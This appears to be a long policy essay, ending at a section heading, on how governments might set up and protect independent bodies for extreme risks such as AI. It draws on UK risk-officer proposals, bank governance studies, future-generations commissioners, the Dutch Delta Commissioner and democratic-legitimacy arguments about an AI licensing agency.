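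In *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach* (2021), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worked out the staff and cost of a government risk system modelled on those of banks and other companies. Departments would remain responsible for their risks, but eight new units of two to six civil servants would work on the extreme ones, including AI, biological threats and failure of the electricity grid. The AI unit would follow progress in the field and bring technical experts into government.

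A government chief risk officer would oversee the departments, assign each risk to a minister, check whether the department's plans were good enough, and regularly assess how vulnerable the country was. A National Extreme Risks Institute would sit outside government, with 13 staff, legal independence and the right to raise its own money. It would audit the system and advise the officer.

Ord notes that chief risk officers in companies get much of their authority from reporting to both the chief executive and the chair of the board's risk committee, who is usually independent. He therefore wanted the government's chief risk officer to report to both the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, and an oversight committee chaired by the head of the institute.

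The whole system would cost £8.26 million a year. About half would pay for staff, and the rest would be a fund for the first changes. If its only benefit were a lower chance of another £300 billion loss, the system would pay for itself by cutting that chance by about 1 in 36,000 a year. But it is cheap because it mostly pays for advice. Most of the cost of a sturdier grid or a stockpile of vaccines would fall on departments, and governments tend to postpone that spending.

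Ord also blames poor forecasting. The government's public risk register had estimated that a new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people in Britain. Planners added volcanic ash to their list of risks only in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011 sent ash over Europe. Ord puts the chance that AI beyond human control causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in ten. This is a personal judgement, but the register's record is reason enough to want someone outside government to check the list.

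### Five years of agreement in principle

The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee soon took up the idea. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), it called for an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer. The office would publish independent analysis, set standards and audit the country's preparations.

The peers considered a minister for resilience and decided against one. Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet Office minister, told them that such a minister would be "starved of funds" for the same reasons that prevention is, and would never have the rank to overrule the Chancellor. The office they proposed could not overrule the Chancellor either. They hoped to solve this with a separate spending target for resilience, based on the gaps the office found. It was the only part of the plan that would have put direct pressure on the Treasury.

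In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers agreed with the principle of stronger accountability but postponed a decision on the office and its head until other reviews, including the Covid-19 Inquiry, had finished. They also agreed with the principle of investing in resilience, but promised further work instead of setting a target.

The same month, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises government spending, also asked for an independent chief risk officer. Senior officials opposed the idea, according to *MPs renew call for government to create chief risk officer role* (Markson, 2022). Alex Chisholm, the civil service's chief operating officer, feared that the post would blur responsibility and let department heads shift theirs onto someone else. Chris Wormald, who ran the health department, doubted that any one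 person could do the job.

Chisholm's objection is weak against the version that MPs and peers wanted. The Government Actuary's Department's *Should the UK have a Chief Risk Officer?* (2022) explains that this officer would not manage risks, and departments would remain responsible for them. The objection is stronger against Ord's version, in which the officer has "overall responsibility for risk management across Government" and holds ministers to account. The minister and the officer could then each blame the other after a power failure.

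In December 2022 the UK government published a Resilience Framework, which created a Head of Resilience, a directorate in the Cabinet Office, a committee of ministers and an annual statement to Parliament. According to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework*, this still left too little separation between the three lines of defence. The centre, a think tank whose staff had helped write *Future Proof*, recommended the Climate Change Committee as a model because it sits outside government and reports to Parliament.

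In *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, a Lords debate on the peers' recommendations, Clement-Jones (2023) complained that the new head would lack enforcement power over departments. He also asked how far ahead the government would look, since the classified risk assessment had used a two-year horizon. The minister conceded that the main focus would be the next five years, the longest a British parliament can last. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted the government to look 15 to 25 years ahead for the worst risks.

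By February 2024 the Public Accounts Committee (2024) could question a Resilience Director and a Head of the Government Risk Profession. Both were civil servants in the departments they were supposed to challenge, the Cabinet Office and the government's finance function.

In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its *Module 1 Report* on Britain's preparations for a pandemic. Presenting it, Hallett described an independent statutory body as the most important of her ten recommendations. The body would advise governments across the United Kingdom, assess their readiness and recommend what they needed. She wanted an interim version within 12 months, so that it could start work before Parliament passed a law.

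In January 2025 the UK Government, now led by a different party, gave much the same answer. It accepted that independent advice and assessment were essential and said that it would spend more time on finding the right solution. It added that ministers would always remain responsible for policy and spending, but this was no reason to refuse Hallett's body, which would not have taken either responsibility away from them. Markson (2025), in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, called the reply a swerve. Hallett criticised "opaque language that conceals a lack of concrete action" in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025).

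In June 2025 UK ministers decided that a new statutory body was not necessary. According to the UK Government (2025), panels of experts will instead examine the country's readiness for major emergencies, one at a time. An outsider will chair each panel, which will read plans and interview officials. The government will publish each panel's findings, except for secret material, and say what it did in response. According to the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026), a trial took place in December 2025, and the panels were due to start work in April 2026.

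The panels could do much of what Hallett wanted. But the Cabinet Office instructs the UK Resilience Academy, a government training body, to convene them, so ministers could end the arrangement without a vote. Each panel's chair is chosen for one risk, so probably nobody outside government will check a few years later whether ministers did what they said they would.

In November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) described the government as apparently complacent and the country as underprepared. The UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) lists the committee's proposals, starting with a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience and a Chief Resilience Officer with the rank of a department's top civil servant. Another group of peers rejected the idea of such a minister in 2021. Letwin's argument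 that the minister would lose every dispute with the Treasury still stands, but two governments have refused to create an independent office, which therefore has no influence at all.

Ord's system therefore remains untested in the country he designed it for. The episode shows that governments of both main parties are reluctant to set up a body whose job includes pointing out their failures, even shortly after a disaster that cost hundreds of billions of pounds.

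### Chief risk officers in banks

Researchers have tested the model in the banks where it was already common. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored 74 large American bank holding companies on how much power their risk managers had. The score depended on whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

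The main measure of danger was a bank's average loss in share value on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, banks that had scored well beforehand had smaller losses of this kind, fewer bad loans and better returns. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year also went with less danger in the next.

Cautious banks may be more likely to hire strong risk officers. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes some of this problem, but directors who become more cautious could still promote the risk officer and cut risky lending at the same time. The study is good evidence that banks with powerful risk officers are safer, but weaker evidence that the officers made them safer.

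Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, measured shareholder returns and return on equity at American banks during the crisis. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board lost significantly less than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive.

This supports Ord's view that a risk officer needs a second boss. But the usual signs of good corporate governance, such as an independent board, made no clear difference or were associated with worse results, which is less encouraging for people who trust ordinary accountability. The researchers' explanation is that before the crisis, boards that served shareholders well pushed banks to take the risks shareholders wanted. A government that is very responsive to voters could take popular risks for the same reason.

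Individual cases show how a bank can bypass its own risk staff. Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, said he lost his job after warning that the bank was growing too fast. HBOS denied the connection, and an accountancy firm's inquiry supported the bank. HBOS had to be rescued in 2008. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022, the year before it failed.

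A bank's chief executive answers to a board, but the British cabinet's closest equivalent is the House of Commons, which the governing party normally controls. Ord's substitute for a board, a committee chaired by the head of a 13-person institute, could embarrass the government but could not dismiss anybody. A link to the legislature would probably be more useful in the United States, where the president's opponents often control Congress.

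Since the crisis, the Federal Reserve has required large American banks to have a chief risk officer and a risk committee, but no outside authority can require this of a government. A bank's risk officer can often set limits that traders must obey, while the officer Ord proposes would have no such power over a minister's spending. The crisis also hit all the banks within about two years, so researchers could see which ones were well prepared, but they will not be able to compare governments this way after an AI catastrophe.

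The bank studies are more relevant to companies that develop AI, which do have boards and chief executives. If the lesson applies there, a developer's safety chief should answer to the board as well as to the chief executive, who wants to release the next model.

### Offices that governments closed or emptied

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 under Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge. Shoham could demand information from ministries and ask for time to write an opinion on a bill, which could delay the bill when the timetable was tight. The commission's main power therefore inconvenienced the legislators who decided whether the commission would continue. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset appointed no successor, and in 2010 it abolished the post. Critics had complained about the cost and about interference in lawmaking.

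Hungary appointed a parliamentary commissioner for future generations, Sándor Fülöp, in 2008. He investigated complaints about environmental damage, and public bodies had to reply to his recommendations. At the start of 2012 the government merged his office into that of a general ombudsman, where the post still exists as a deputy's job with fewer powers and staff. Hungary's fiscal council, a group of independent economists who checked the budget, lasted less than two years in its original form. After the council criticised the new government's plans in 2010, the government stopped funding its staff.

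These two cases are weaker evidence about how to design watchdogs than they seem. Viktor Orbán's party had two thirds of the seats in parliament and could rewrite the constitution, so hardly any legal protection would have held.

After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, President Obama's staff set up a unit for global health security in the US National Security Council. President Trump's staff dissolved it in 2018 by merging it with others. After Covid, Congress tried to prevent another such dissolution by creating the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in law. The office opened in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general, with a staff of roughly 20.

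After Trump returned to the presidency in 2025, staff left the office and he did not replace them. By the middle of the year, press reports described it as almost empty. He did not need to repeal that law, because it made the office permanent without requiring anyone to fill it. An AI watchdog's founding law could reduce this danger by setting a minimum staff and naming who takes over when the top post is vacant, though a president might ignore those rules.

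A statute does help agencies survive in some countries. Australia's new government closed the Climate Commission, which had no statutory basis, almost immediately after taking office in 2013. It also tried to abolish the Climate Change Authority, which was set up by statute, but could not get the bill through the Senate. The Authority survived with far fewer staff.

### Advisers that lasted

Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who serves a seven-year term, since 2016. The founding act sets broad goals for public bodies, such as a more equal and more resilient Wales. The commissioner can review what a public body does and make recommendations. The body must publish its response and must follow the recommendations unless it has a good reason not to.

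Supporters often credit the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, with helping to stop a motorway near Newport. She opposed the road, and the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it in 2019 against a planning inspector's recommendation. But Drakeford cited the cost as well as the environmental damage, so her influence is unclear. The Auditor General for Wales concluded in 2025 that the act was not bringing about the intended system-wide change.

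The British Climate Change Committee monitors the government's progress against legal caps on emissions. The Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to set a cap for each five-year period, about 12 years in advance. The committee recommends the level, and a government that chooses a different one must explain why. Ministers must also respond to the committee's yearly progress report. They followed its advice on the level of the first six caps. In 2022 and 2024, campaign groups persuaded the High Court that the government's plans for meeting the caps were unlawful.

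The committee also advises on adapting to floods and heatwaves, where the act sets no caps. It has found the country's preparations inadequate year after year, and in 2025 it reported that progress was too slow or had stalled. The same organisation advises on both emissions and adaptation under the same act, so the contrast suggests that binding caps matter more than the quality of the adviser. Adaptation is also harder to measure and brings in less private investment, which may explain part of the difference.

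Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021), in *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates*, examined about a decade of parliamentary debates and found that politicians of different parties relied on analysis by the UK's Climate Change Committee. The study measured the committee's influence on debate rather than on emissions. UK emissions have roughly halved since 1990, but coal was already in decline before the committee was created in 2008, and no study can cleanly separate the committee's effect from the effects of gas prices, European rules and cheaper wind power.

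Hardly any MPs voted against the Climate Change Act in 2008. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it. The former Conservative prime minister Theresa May objected, as did the main employers' organisation, whose members had invested expecting the emissions caps to stay. Repeal would need a majority in Parliament, and a statutory adviser cannot stop a party that wins an election on a promise to abolish it.

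Fiscal councils, which check governments' budget forecasts, are the best-studied watchdogs. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2019), in *Independent fiscal councils*, found that countries with a council made more accurate and less optimistic forecasts and kept more closely to their own budget rules. Part of this is probably selection, since responsible governments may be more likely to create councils. Still, outsiders can tell whether a council is any good, because each forecast can be compared with the real figure within a year or two.

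Britain's fiscal council, the Office for Budget Responsibility, also shows that a watchdog can have influence without the power to block policy. Liz Truss's government declined the office's offer of a forecast before its 2022 tax cuts, and the missing forecast added to the alarm in the bond market. A 2024 law lets the office publish its own assessment if a government tries this again. An AI watchdog would not have bond investors responding to its warnings.

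### The Dutch Delta Commissioner

More than half of the Netherlands is at risk of flooding, and a storm in 1953 killed 1,836 people there. In 2008, a government commission reported that the country needed stronger defences against rising seas. It could cite no recent Dutch flood, although the flooding of New Orleans in 2005 had worried Dutch engineers. The government appointed a Delta Commissioner in 2010, and a law made the post permanent in 2012.

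The commissioner draws up a programme of works each year after talks with ministries, provinces, towns and the water boards, which maintain the dykes and raise their own taxes. The government sends the programme to parliament with the budget in September. A separate Delta Fund, worth well over €1 billion a year and planned more than a decade ahead, pays the national government's share of the cost.

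Since 2017 the law has also required that, by 2050, nobody who lives behind a dyke face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood. Engineers translate this into a maximum chance of failure for each stretch of dyke, so inspectors can identify the stretches that are too weak. The limit is about 20 times the risk that the American nuclear regulator's safety goal allows from a reactor, but it is binding, and parliament has agreed to pay for meeting it.

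This is the strongest example of a long-lived national body for rare disasters, but its head has little independence. The commissioner works under the infrastructure minister, and ministers can overrule the commissioner's advice. The standard and the fund provide the commitment, because a government that wanted to neglect the dykes would have to change a law, divert money from the fund or publicly fall behind schedule.

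The commissioner has had less success where there is no standard and no fund. In 2021 Peter Glas, then the commissioner, warned that a large share of the country's planned new homes would be in places with a high risk of flooding or subsidence. Ministers promised in 2022 that water and soil would determine where people built, but the next government weakened this to taking water and soil into account.

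Nobody has measured how much difference the commissioner made. The Netherlands was spending heavily on dykes long before 2010 and would probably have continued without one. Outsiders can still check the work, including how many kilometres of dyke meet the standard and how much money the fund has left.

### Why some bodies survive

Four things might protect such a body: a binding target, its own funding, a duty on ministers to respond, and people who would lose something if it were weakened. The table covers the first three.

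| Body | Binding target | Own fund | Duty to respond | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commission | No | No | No | Empty from 2006, abolished in 2010 |
| Hungary's commissioner | No | No | Yes | Reduced to a deputy's post in 2012 |
| US pandemic office | No | No | No | Almost empty by mid-2025 |
| Welsh commissioner | Broad goals only | No | Yes | Still at work |
| Climate Change Committee | Yes, for emissions | No | Yes | Still at work, but the Conservatives promise repeal |
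| Delta Commissioner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Still at work |

Six cases cannot prove a rule, and the bodies that survived are all in countries where governments usually respect the law. The table suggests that a duty to respond is not enough to ensure survival, since Hungary had one. A separate fund is not essential either, though the Dutch record suggests it helps get things built.

The fourth protection may matter most. Millions of Dutch voters live below sea level, and British energy companies stand to gain or lose money from the emissions caps. Future generations cannot vote or lobby, which may be why offices set up in their name have been among the easiest to close. An AI watchdog could win defenders by also dealing with harms that people already notice, such as fraud, though its staff might then spend most of their time on those harms.

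Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, argue that New Zealand would need such a body to be anticipatory, central, coordinating, apolitical, transparent, adaptive and accountable. These qualities describe a good adviser, but they do not include funding or any power to make ministers act. Shoham's commission arguably had several of them and was still abolished.

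A binding target is the hardest of the protections to copy for AI, because the field has nothing like the Dutch engineers' centuries of experience with water. A law could set targets for things people can count, such as the share of the most capable models that outsiders test before release, or the number of days a developer takes to fix a serious flaw. Such targets would be closer to the Dutch rule for a stretch of dyke than to the limit on deaths.

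Most claims about these bodies' influence come from the bodies themselves or their supporters. A new body could make its influence easier to measure by publishing every recommendation with the minister's answer and the date of any later action. Researchers could then count how often ministers changed course after a warning, and how often they were already planning to.

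## Objections from democracy and the replies to them

Because most of the risk offices that governments closed or ignored could only give advice, few people called them undemocratic. An agency that can keep an AI model off the market is more open to that charge.

Suppose five officials with 14-year terms refuse a licence for a model that hospitals and small firms are waiting for. They base the refusal on tests that other experts dispute. The decision costs one company's investors billions of dollars, sends its customers to rivals and may weaken the country against a foreign power. Voters who think the officials are wrong cannot remove them. If advanced AI changes wages, wealth and military strength as much as its developers expect, such decisions could matter more than the tax code, which democracies leave to elected politicians.

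The democratic objection may be about consent, since voters in 2035 would live under an arrangement that an earlier majority chose. It may also be about accountability. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, published in The Regulatory Review, Paul Tucker writes that citizens of a democracy can despise a government without giving up on the system, because they can vote the government out. But "we cannot vote out our unelected governors", he adds, so a bad enough mistake by an agency could turn people against the system itself.

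The remaining objection is that officials settle questions of value while appearing to settle technical ones. Even central banks, whose job is fairly narrow, do this. After Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, the pound fell and the Bank of England expected inflation to exceed its target. According to van 't Klooster in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy*, the Bank chose not to raise interest rates, arguing that raising them would put 250,000 people out of work. That may well have been the right choice, but in making it the Bank weighed some people's savings against other people's jobs.

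An AI agency would face harder choices. In the invented case that opened the argument for an agency, blocking a model saved a thousand lives on average. Suppose the model would also improve medical diagnosis enough to save 2,000 lives over the same period. An official who counts expected deaths would release it. An official who thinks a million deaths at once are far worse than a million scattered ones might block it, and testing could not show which official is right.

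### Whether a people can tie itself to the mast

The usual reply to the objection about consent draws on the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. In 1979 the philosopher Jon Elster made this the standard example of precommitment. Blinder uses it to defend the Federal Reserve, arguing that Congress tied its own hands by a democratic vote and can untie them whenever it likes.

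The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron rejects the comparison with Ulysses, and *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis, 2009) sets out his reasons. Ulysses is one man whose judgement is clear before the Sirens' song and clouded during it, whereas an earlier majority and a later one are different groups of people who honestly disagree. Nobody is entitled to call the earlier view the nation's real opinion. Ulysses' crew also carry out an exact order, while judges and officials have to interpret vague words. Waldron thinks a country worried about brief fits of panic could simply make its legislature wait before voting.

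Elster came to agree with much of this. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he writes that a society has "neither an ego nor an id", and he has credited the historian Jens Arup Seip with the remark that people in politics try to bind only others. That is close to Terry Moe's account of why American agencies take the form they do. Pelc (2026), in an essay also titled *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. A government that wants to release a model against an agency's advice may be giving in to temptation, or it may have noticed that the agency is wrong.

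Kis accepts both of Waldron's points and still defends precommitment. He notes that these points would also rule out parliaments, because members of parliament take no binding orders from voters and often disagree with them. His own argument compares procedures instead of states of mind. Even if nobody ever goes mad, people have a reason to commit themselves to one procedure over another if it is more likely to reach correct answers.

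He starts from a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each of 10,001 voters has a 51% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if poor information lowers each voter's chance to 49%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. A single vote almost never decides a national election, so most citizens have little reason to study complicated issues, while representatives have time, staff and a real chance of affecting the result.

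Only half of this defence applies to an AI agency. Its staff would probably know more than legislators and estimate dangers better, because they could work on the subject full time and see test results that are too dangerous to publish. But Kis also argues that representatives listen to distant groups because they need their votes. Officials with 14-year terms do not need votes, so the agency would probably be worse than a parliament at noticing whom its decisions hurt.

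Waldron's main target is constitutional rights that courts enforce against elected legislatures. An ordinary law binds later majorities much less. British MPs could abolish an AI agency by a simple majority, although in the United States repeal would usually need 60 of the 100 senators and the president's signature. This power of repeal is a better answer to Waldron than the original vote to create the agency because, as he points out, a people could vote for an undemocratic policy without making it democratic (discussed in González-Ricoy 2013, *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*).

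AI also differs from monetary policy because a later government can release a blocked model at any time, but nobody can recall the copies once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. A block can therefore leave the next majority with more choices than a release would. It does not preserve every choice, since a country may lose its lead during the delay and patients may die waiting for a treatment.

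### Goals that voters already share

Another reply is that officials only pursue aims the public has chosen. Blinder says the Federal Reserve is democratic partly because Congress set its goals, politicians appoint its leaders, and the bank owes the public an explanation of what it does. He would still leave some decisions, such as those on abortion and capital punishment, to politicians, although both have scientific aspects. Giandomenico Majone thinks that independent bodies can justify themselves by results where a policy makes nearly everybody better off, but that only a majority vote can justify taking from some people to give to others.

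The economist Paul Samuelson told Congress in 1964 that America had no place for a central bank "answerable for its decisions and conduct only to its own discretion". Van 't Klooster replies that a strict rule against unelected officials making political choices would also rule out competition authorities and most military command, and would even stop voters from choosing an independent central bank. He would let a government delegate if it can show that better policy makes up for its loss of control. An AI agency is harder to justify by that standard than an old-fashioned central bank, because a government that gives up control over AI releases also gives up some control over its industrial, defence and foreign policy.

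Goals that sound settled also leave much undecided. The European Central Bank (ECB) has a main goal of stable prices and a secondary one of supporting the European Union's general economic policies, which include protecting the environment. Van 't Klooster and Monnet (2024) report in *Mandates are Never Narrow* that the bank referred to its secondary mandate in only 11 speeches between 1998 and 2019, and that in 2021 it effectively gave itself a climate role. They favour greener central banks but object that the ECB largely made this change without the EU's elected bodies. De Boer and van 't Klooster (2020), in *The ECB, the Courts and the Issue of Democratic Legitimacy After Weiss*, call such cases "democratic authorization gaps", meaning important choices with no clear basis in the mandate.

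An AI agency would have to make many judgments about what its mandate covers. Officials who must prevent "mass harm" could decide in a few years that sudden mass unemployment counts, or that election propaganda does. They could also decide that a danger legislators had in mind was too speculative to act on. Voters who agree that catastrophe is bad have not agreed to any of these decisions.

### People who cannot vote yet

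An AI disaster would also affect people who do not exist yet, and present voters may not consider their interests. Israel, Hungary and Wales have created offices for future generations, and political theorists have suggested protections that go beyond these. Kristian Skagen Ekeli, for example, would let a third of legislators delay a bill until after the next election if they think it threatens future generations.

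An agency's decisions would depend heavily on how much weight it gave future people. Suppose a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the expected loss is 800,000 lives. Adding the 100 billion people who would be born over the next 750 years or so, at about today's birth rate, raises it to 10.8 million. An official who counted future people equally with the living would accept a burden more than 13 times as large to prevent the same risk. If voters should settle any question of value, they should settle this one, so the argument from future people gives officials a reason to act but also makes it less acceptable for them to decide alone.

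This argument also applies to fewer cases than its supporters may expect. If the danger is a few years away and falls short of extinction, most of the victims are alive now and many of them can vote. Future people would also suffer if officials delayed a useful technology, and nobody can ask them what they would prefer.

In a more promising version, the political theorist Dennis Thompson sees present citizens as trustees who should preserve their successors' ability to govern themselves. Loss of human control over AI would destroy that ability, so a democracy could limit its own power to take that risk for the same reason that it forbids a majority to cancel elections. This is a good argument for an agency that guards against loss of control, but it does little to justify one that deals with AI-assisted hacking, because elections would go on as before after an attack.

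### Tucker's tests applied to blocking a model

Tucker gives the most detailed account of when delegation is compatible with democracy. He argues that expertise alone does not justify delegation, because experts can publish advice and let politicians decide. He also argues that a temptation to break promises is not enough, because almost every part of government has one. His book *Unelected Power* (2018) sets seven conditions for delegation, to be applied only after wide public debate. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints these conditions.

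The legislature must be able to specify the agency's goal. A goal of preventing AI catastrophe leaves open how much risk is acceptable. The legislature could set a limit, such as keeping the annual chance of a million deaths below 1 in 10,000, but nobody could check whether the agency had achieved it. A ban on models that, under a published test, give untrained people measurable help with making a listed pathogen would be specific and checkable, though it would cover only part of the danger.

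Before a society delegates a policy to an independent agency, its preferences must be reasonably stable and concern a major social cost. In *Unelected Power* and slides for a 2018 lecture, Tucker (2018) contrasts financial stability, which meets this test, with environmental policy, which does not. Voters agree that banking crises are bad but are deeply divided over the environment. AI has something in common with both, because everybody wants to avoid a catastrophe but few agree on what to give up to avoid one.

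The government must also have a settled policy that it would struggle to keep. The struggle is fairly easy to show for AI, since a government that has promised to withdraw dangerous models will hesitate once hospitals depend on one. It is less clear that governments have a settled policy on AI.

Tucker also asks whether the agency's tools will work and whether experts outside it can judge its performance. Refusing a licence stops legal sales in one country, but not theft or a foreign release. Scientists disagree about how well current tests predict real harm, and many of the people best able to judge the agency work for the companies it would regulate.

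The hardest condition for an AI agency to meet is that officials must not make big choices about who gains, society's values or the balance of political power. Blocking one company's model helps particular rivals, and weighing cures against disasters is a choice about values. Central banks do not fully meet this condition either. *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* argues that strictly banning distributional choices would end central banks' independence, because monetary policy now has large effects on who gets what, and that this would be as undesirable as leaving those effects unchecked. The condition is therefore best treated as a matter of degree, and an agency that applies one published test to every developer comes closer to meeting it.

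The legislature must be able to oversee the agency. Tucker's slides describe bank supervision as a "trust us" regime because supervisors cannot publish a bank's condition, so outsiders learn that supervisors failed only when the bank fails. Evidence that a model can help someone make a pathogen is just as hard to publish. Legislators with security clearance could read it, but they could not tell voters what they had seen.

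Finally, society must be able to honour officials for doing the job well, so that concern for their reputation keeps them committed to it. Central bankers can point to low inflation. An AI official who prevents a disaster has no visible result to show, though other specialists could still respect careful work.

The result depends heavily on how much the legislature decides for itself. The table compares an agency that has a general duty to prevent catastrophe with one that only applies tests the legislature has approved.

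| Tucker's condition | General duty to prevent catastrophe | Duty to apply approved tests |
|---|---|---|
| Goal specified | No | Yes |
| Stable preferences about a major cost | On the harm, not on the price | Better, if the tests have support from several parties |
| Problem of commitment | Yes | Yes |
| Tools that work, with outside experts | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| No big choices on gains, values or power | No | Mostly met |
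| Legislature able to oversee | Partly | Better, since it can compare decisions with the tests |
| Officials can earn esteem | Hard | Somewhat easier |

Even the narrower body would have trouble following Tucker's rule that independent agencies should not impose ruinous fines, because losing a licence could be worse than any fine for a developer with one major product. Courts would probably need to look closely at decisions to revoke a licence. Tucker also thinks an agency with several goals should have them in strict order of priority. If safety came first, even a tiny risk would outweigh any benefit, so the legislature would need to define "safe enough" for this order to make sense.

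### Overrides, expiry dates and votes on risk

Several designs let politicians override an independent agency, but only in public. Under section 19 of the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury can give the Bank directions on monetary policy if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. It must consult the governor first and put its order before Parliament. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months in any case. No government used this power in the Bank's first 25 years of independence. In 1967 Canada gave its finance minister a similar power to issue written, public directions, after the governor and the government had clashed in 1961 over who was responsible for monetary policy.

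Tucker accepts that politicians may override an agency if the law explicitly provides for it and they do so openly. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of his book, likewise reports that politicians who think an agency is failing should have to object publicly. An old story shows the risk of having no override. Elster quotes Spinoza's praise for Persian laws that even the king could not repeal, with a reference to the Book of Daniel, in which the king regrets his decree but has to throw Daniel to the lions anyway.

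The British timetable would need to change for AI. If ministers released a blocked model and Parliament rejected their order 28 days later, criminals might already have used the model, and if its weights were public, it could not be withdrawn. Parliament would need to vote before a release. An order to stop a model that the agency had approved could take effect at once and face a vote afterwards, because a month's delay is usually easier to put right than a release.

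If an agency's charter has an expiry date, later majorities must decide whether to renew it. Downey (2021), in *Democratizing Money*, argues that Congress should regularly renew the Federal Reserve's charter and give it yearly guidance on credit, so that legislators keep using the power they have delegated. The United States has tried expiring charters. The First Bank of the United States lost its charter in 1811 when renewal failed by one vote in the House and by the vice president's casting vote in the Senate. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the Second Bank's renewal in 1832. Congress gave the Federal Reserve banks 20-year charters in 1913 and made the charters permanent in 1927.

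If an AI agency had an expiry date, its opponents could end it just by preventing a vote to renew it. A safer rule would require legislators to vote on the risk thresholds every two years and would keep the old thresholds in force until they agreed on new ones.

Hughes, in *Banking on Democracy*, thinks Downey asks too much of Congress, and wonders whether it would also choose which antitrust cases to bring and how to test food. He points out that Congress already changes the Federal Reserve's powers often. His objection is strong against legislators deciding individual cases but weaker against their voting on general standards. Blinder describes a model for such votes. When Congress could not agree on which military bases to close, it asked a commission to draw up a list, then accepted or rejected it as a whole. An AI agency could likewise propose all its thresholds together, so that companies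 could not lobby to change just one. This arrangement depends on Congress agreeing to use it, and Congress has refused the Pentagon's requests for further rounds of closures since 2005.

Elected politicians can also advise without giving orders. According to *European Parliament decides to follow approach on ECB* (2023), from the Amsterdam research centre ACES, the Parliament did this in a 2023 resolution that offered the ECB input on its secondary mandate, an approach the bank's president, Christine Lagarde, had endorsed. Van 't Klooster and Monnet would add a council that collects a range of opinions and gives Parliament its own experts, so Parliament would depend less on the central bank to understand the bank's work.

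A citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to study a question, is well suited to deciding how much risk to accept. In an evenly divided group of 99, each member has about an 8% chance of casting the deciding vote, compared with about 1 in 15,000 at best in an electorate of 150 million, so members have much more reason to learn the subject. In Ireland, 64% of a citizens' assembly voted to recommend legal abortion without restriction as to reason, and 66% of voters supported legalisation in the 2018 referendum. But in France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of the 2019 and 2020 climate convention "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them, and the convention's members later rated the government's response poorly. Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, but no country has let a citizens' panel set a binding limit on risk.

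### What people think of rule by experts

Surveys find considerable support for giving experts power. In the Pew Research Center's 2023 survey of 24 countries, a median of 58% said it would be good for experts, not elected officials, to make decisions according to what they think is best for the country. In 2017, across a different set of 38 countries, the median was 49%. But 77% in the 2023 survey also thought well of representative democracy, so many people like both. Such questions probably exaggerate support, because "experts" is a flattering word and respondents don't learn who the experts would be or what they would decide.

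Public support for expert decision-making looks more limited in experiments that describe the procedure in more detail. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between imaginary procedures that differ in several ways at once, such as who drafts a policy and who makes the final decision. Bertsou's *When Do People Delegate Decisions to Experts?* reports experiments of this kind across Europe, in which respondents welcomed experts most clearly in designing policy and carrying it out. *Beyond parliamentarism* (Vittori et al., 2024) cites this work and another study as suggesting that people would rather have experts consulted before parliament decides than have experts decide. This advisory role is closer to that of a risk office than to that of an agency that can overrule ministers.

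Bertsou and Pastorella (2016), in *Attitudes in established democracies show there is still a place*, found that distrust of representative institutions, along with a belief in democracy as a system, drives people to want more power for experts. An AI agency might therefore lose support quickly if its leaders seemed close to the government. In experiments published in 2019, Peter Esaiasson and colleagues found that people's acceptance of a decision depends much more on whether they like the result than on who made it. People who support independent experts in general may still object when an agency withdraws an AI model they use every day.

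A 2025 Gallup survey found that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and about seven in ten wanted independent experts to test AI systems. Neither finding shows that people would let those experts overrule a president. A better survey would describe a popular model with a disputed test result, then vary whether a minister, a legislature or an agency blocks the model.

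### When insulation provokes a backlash

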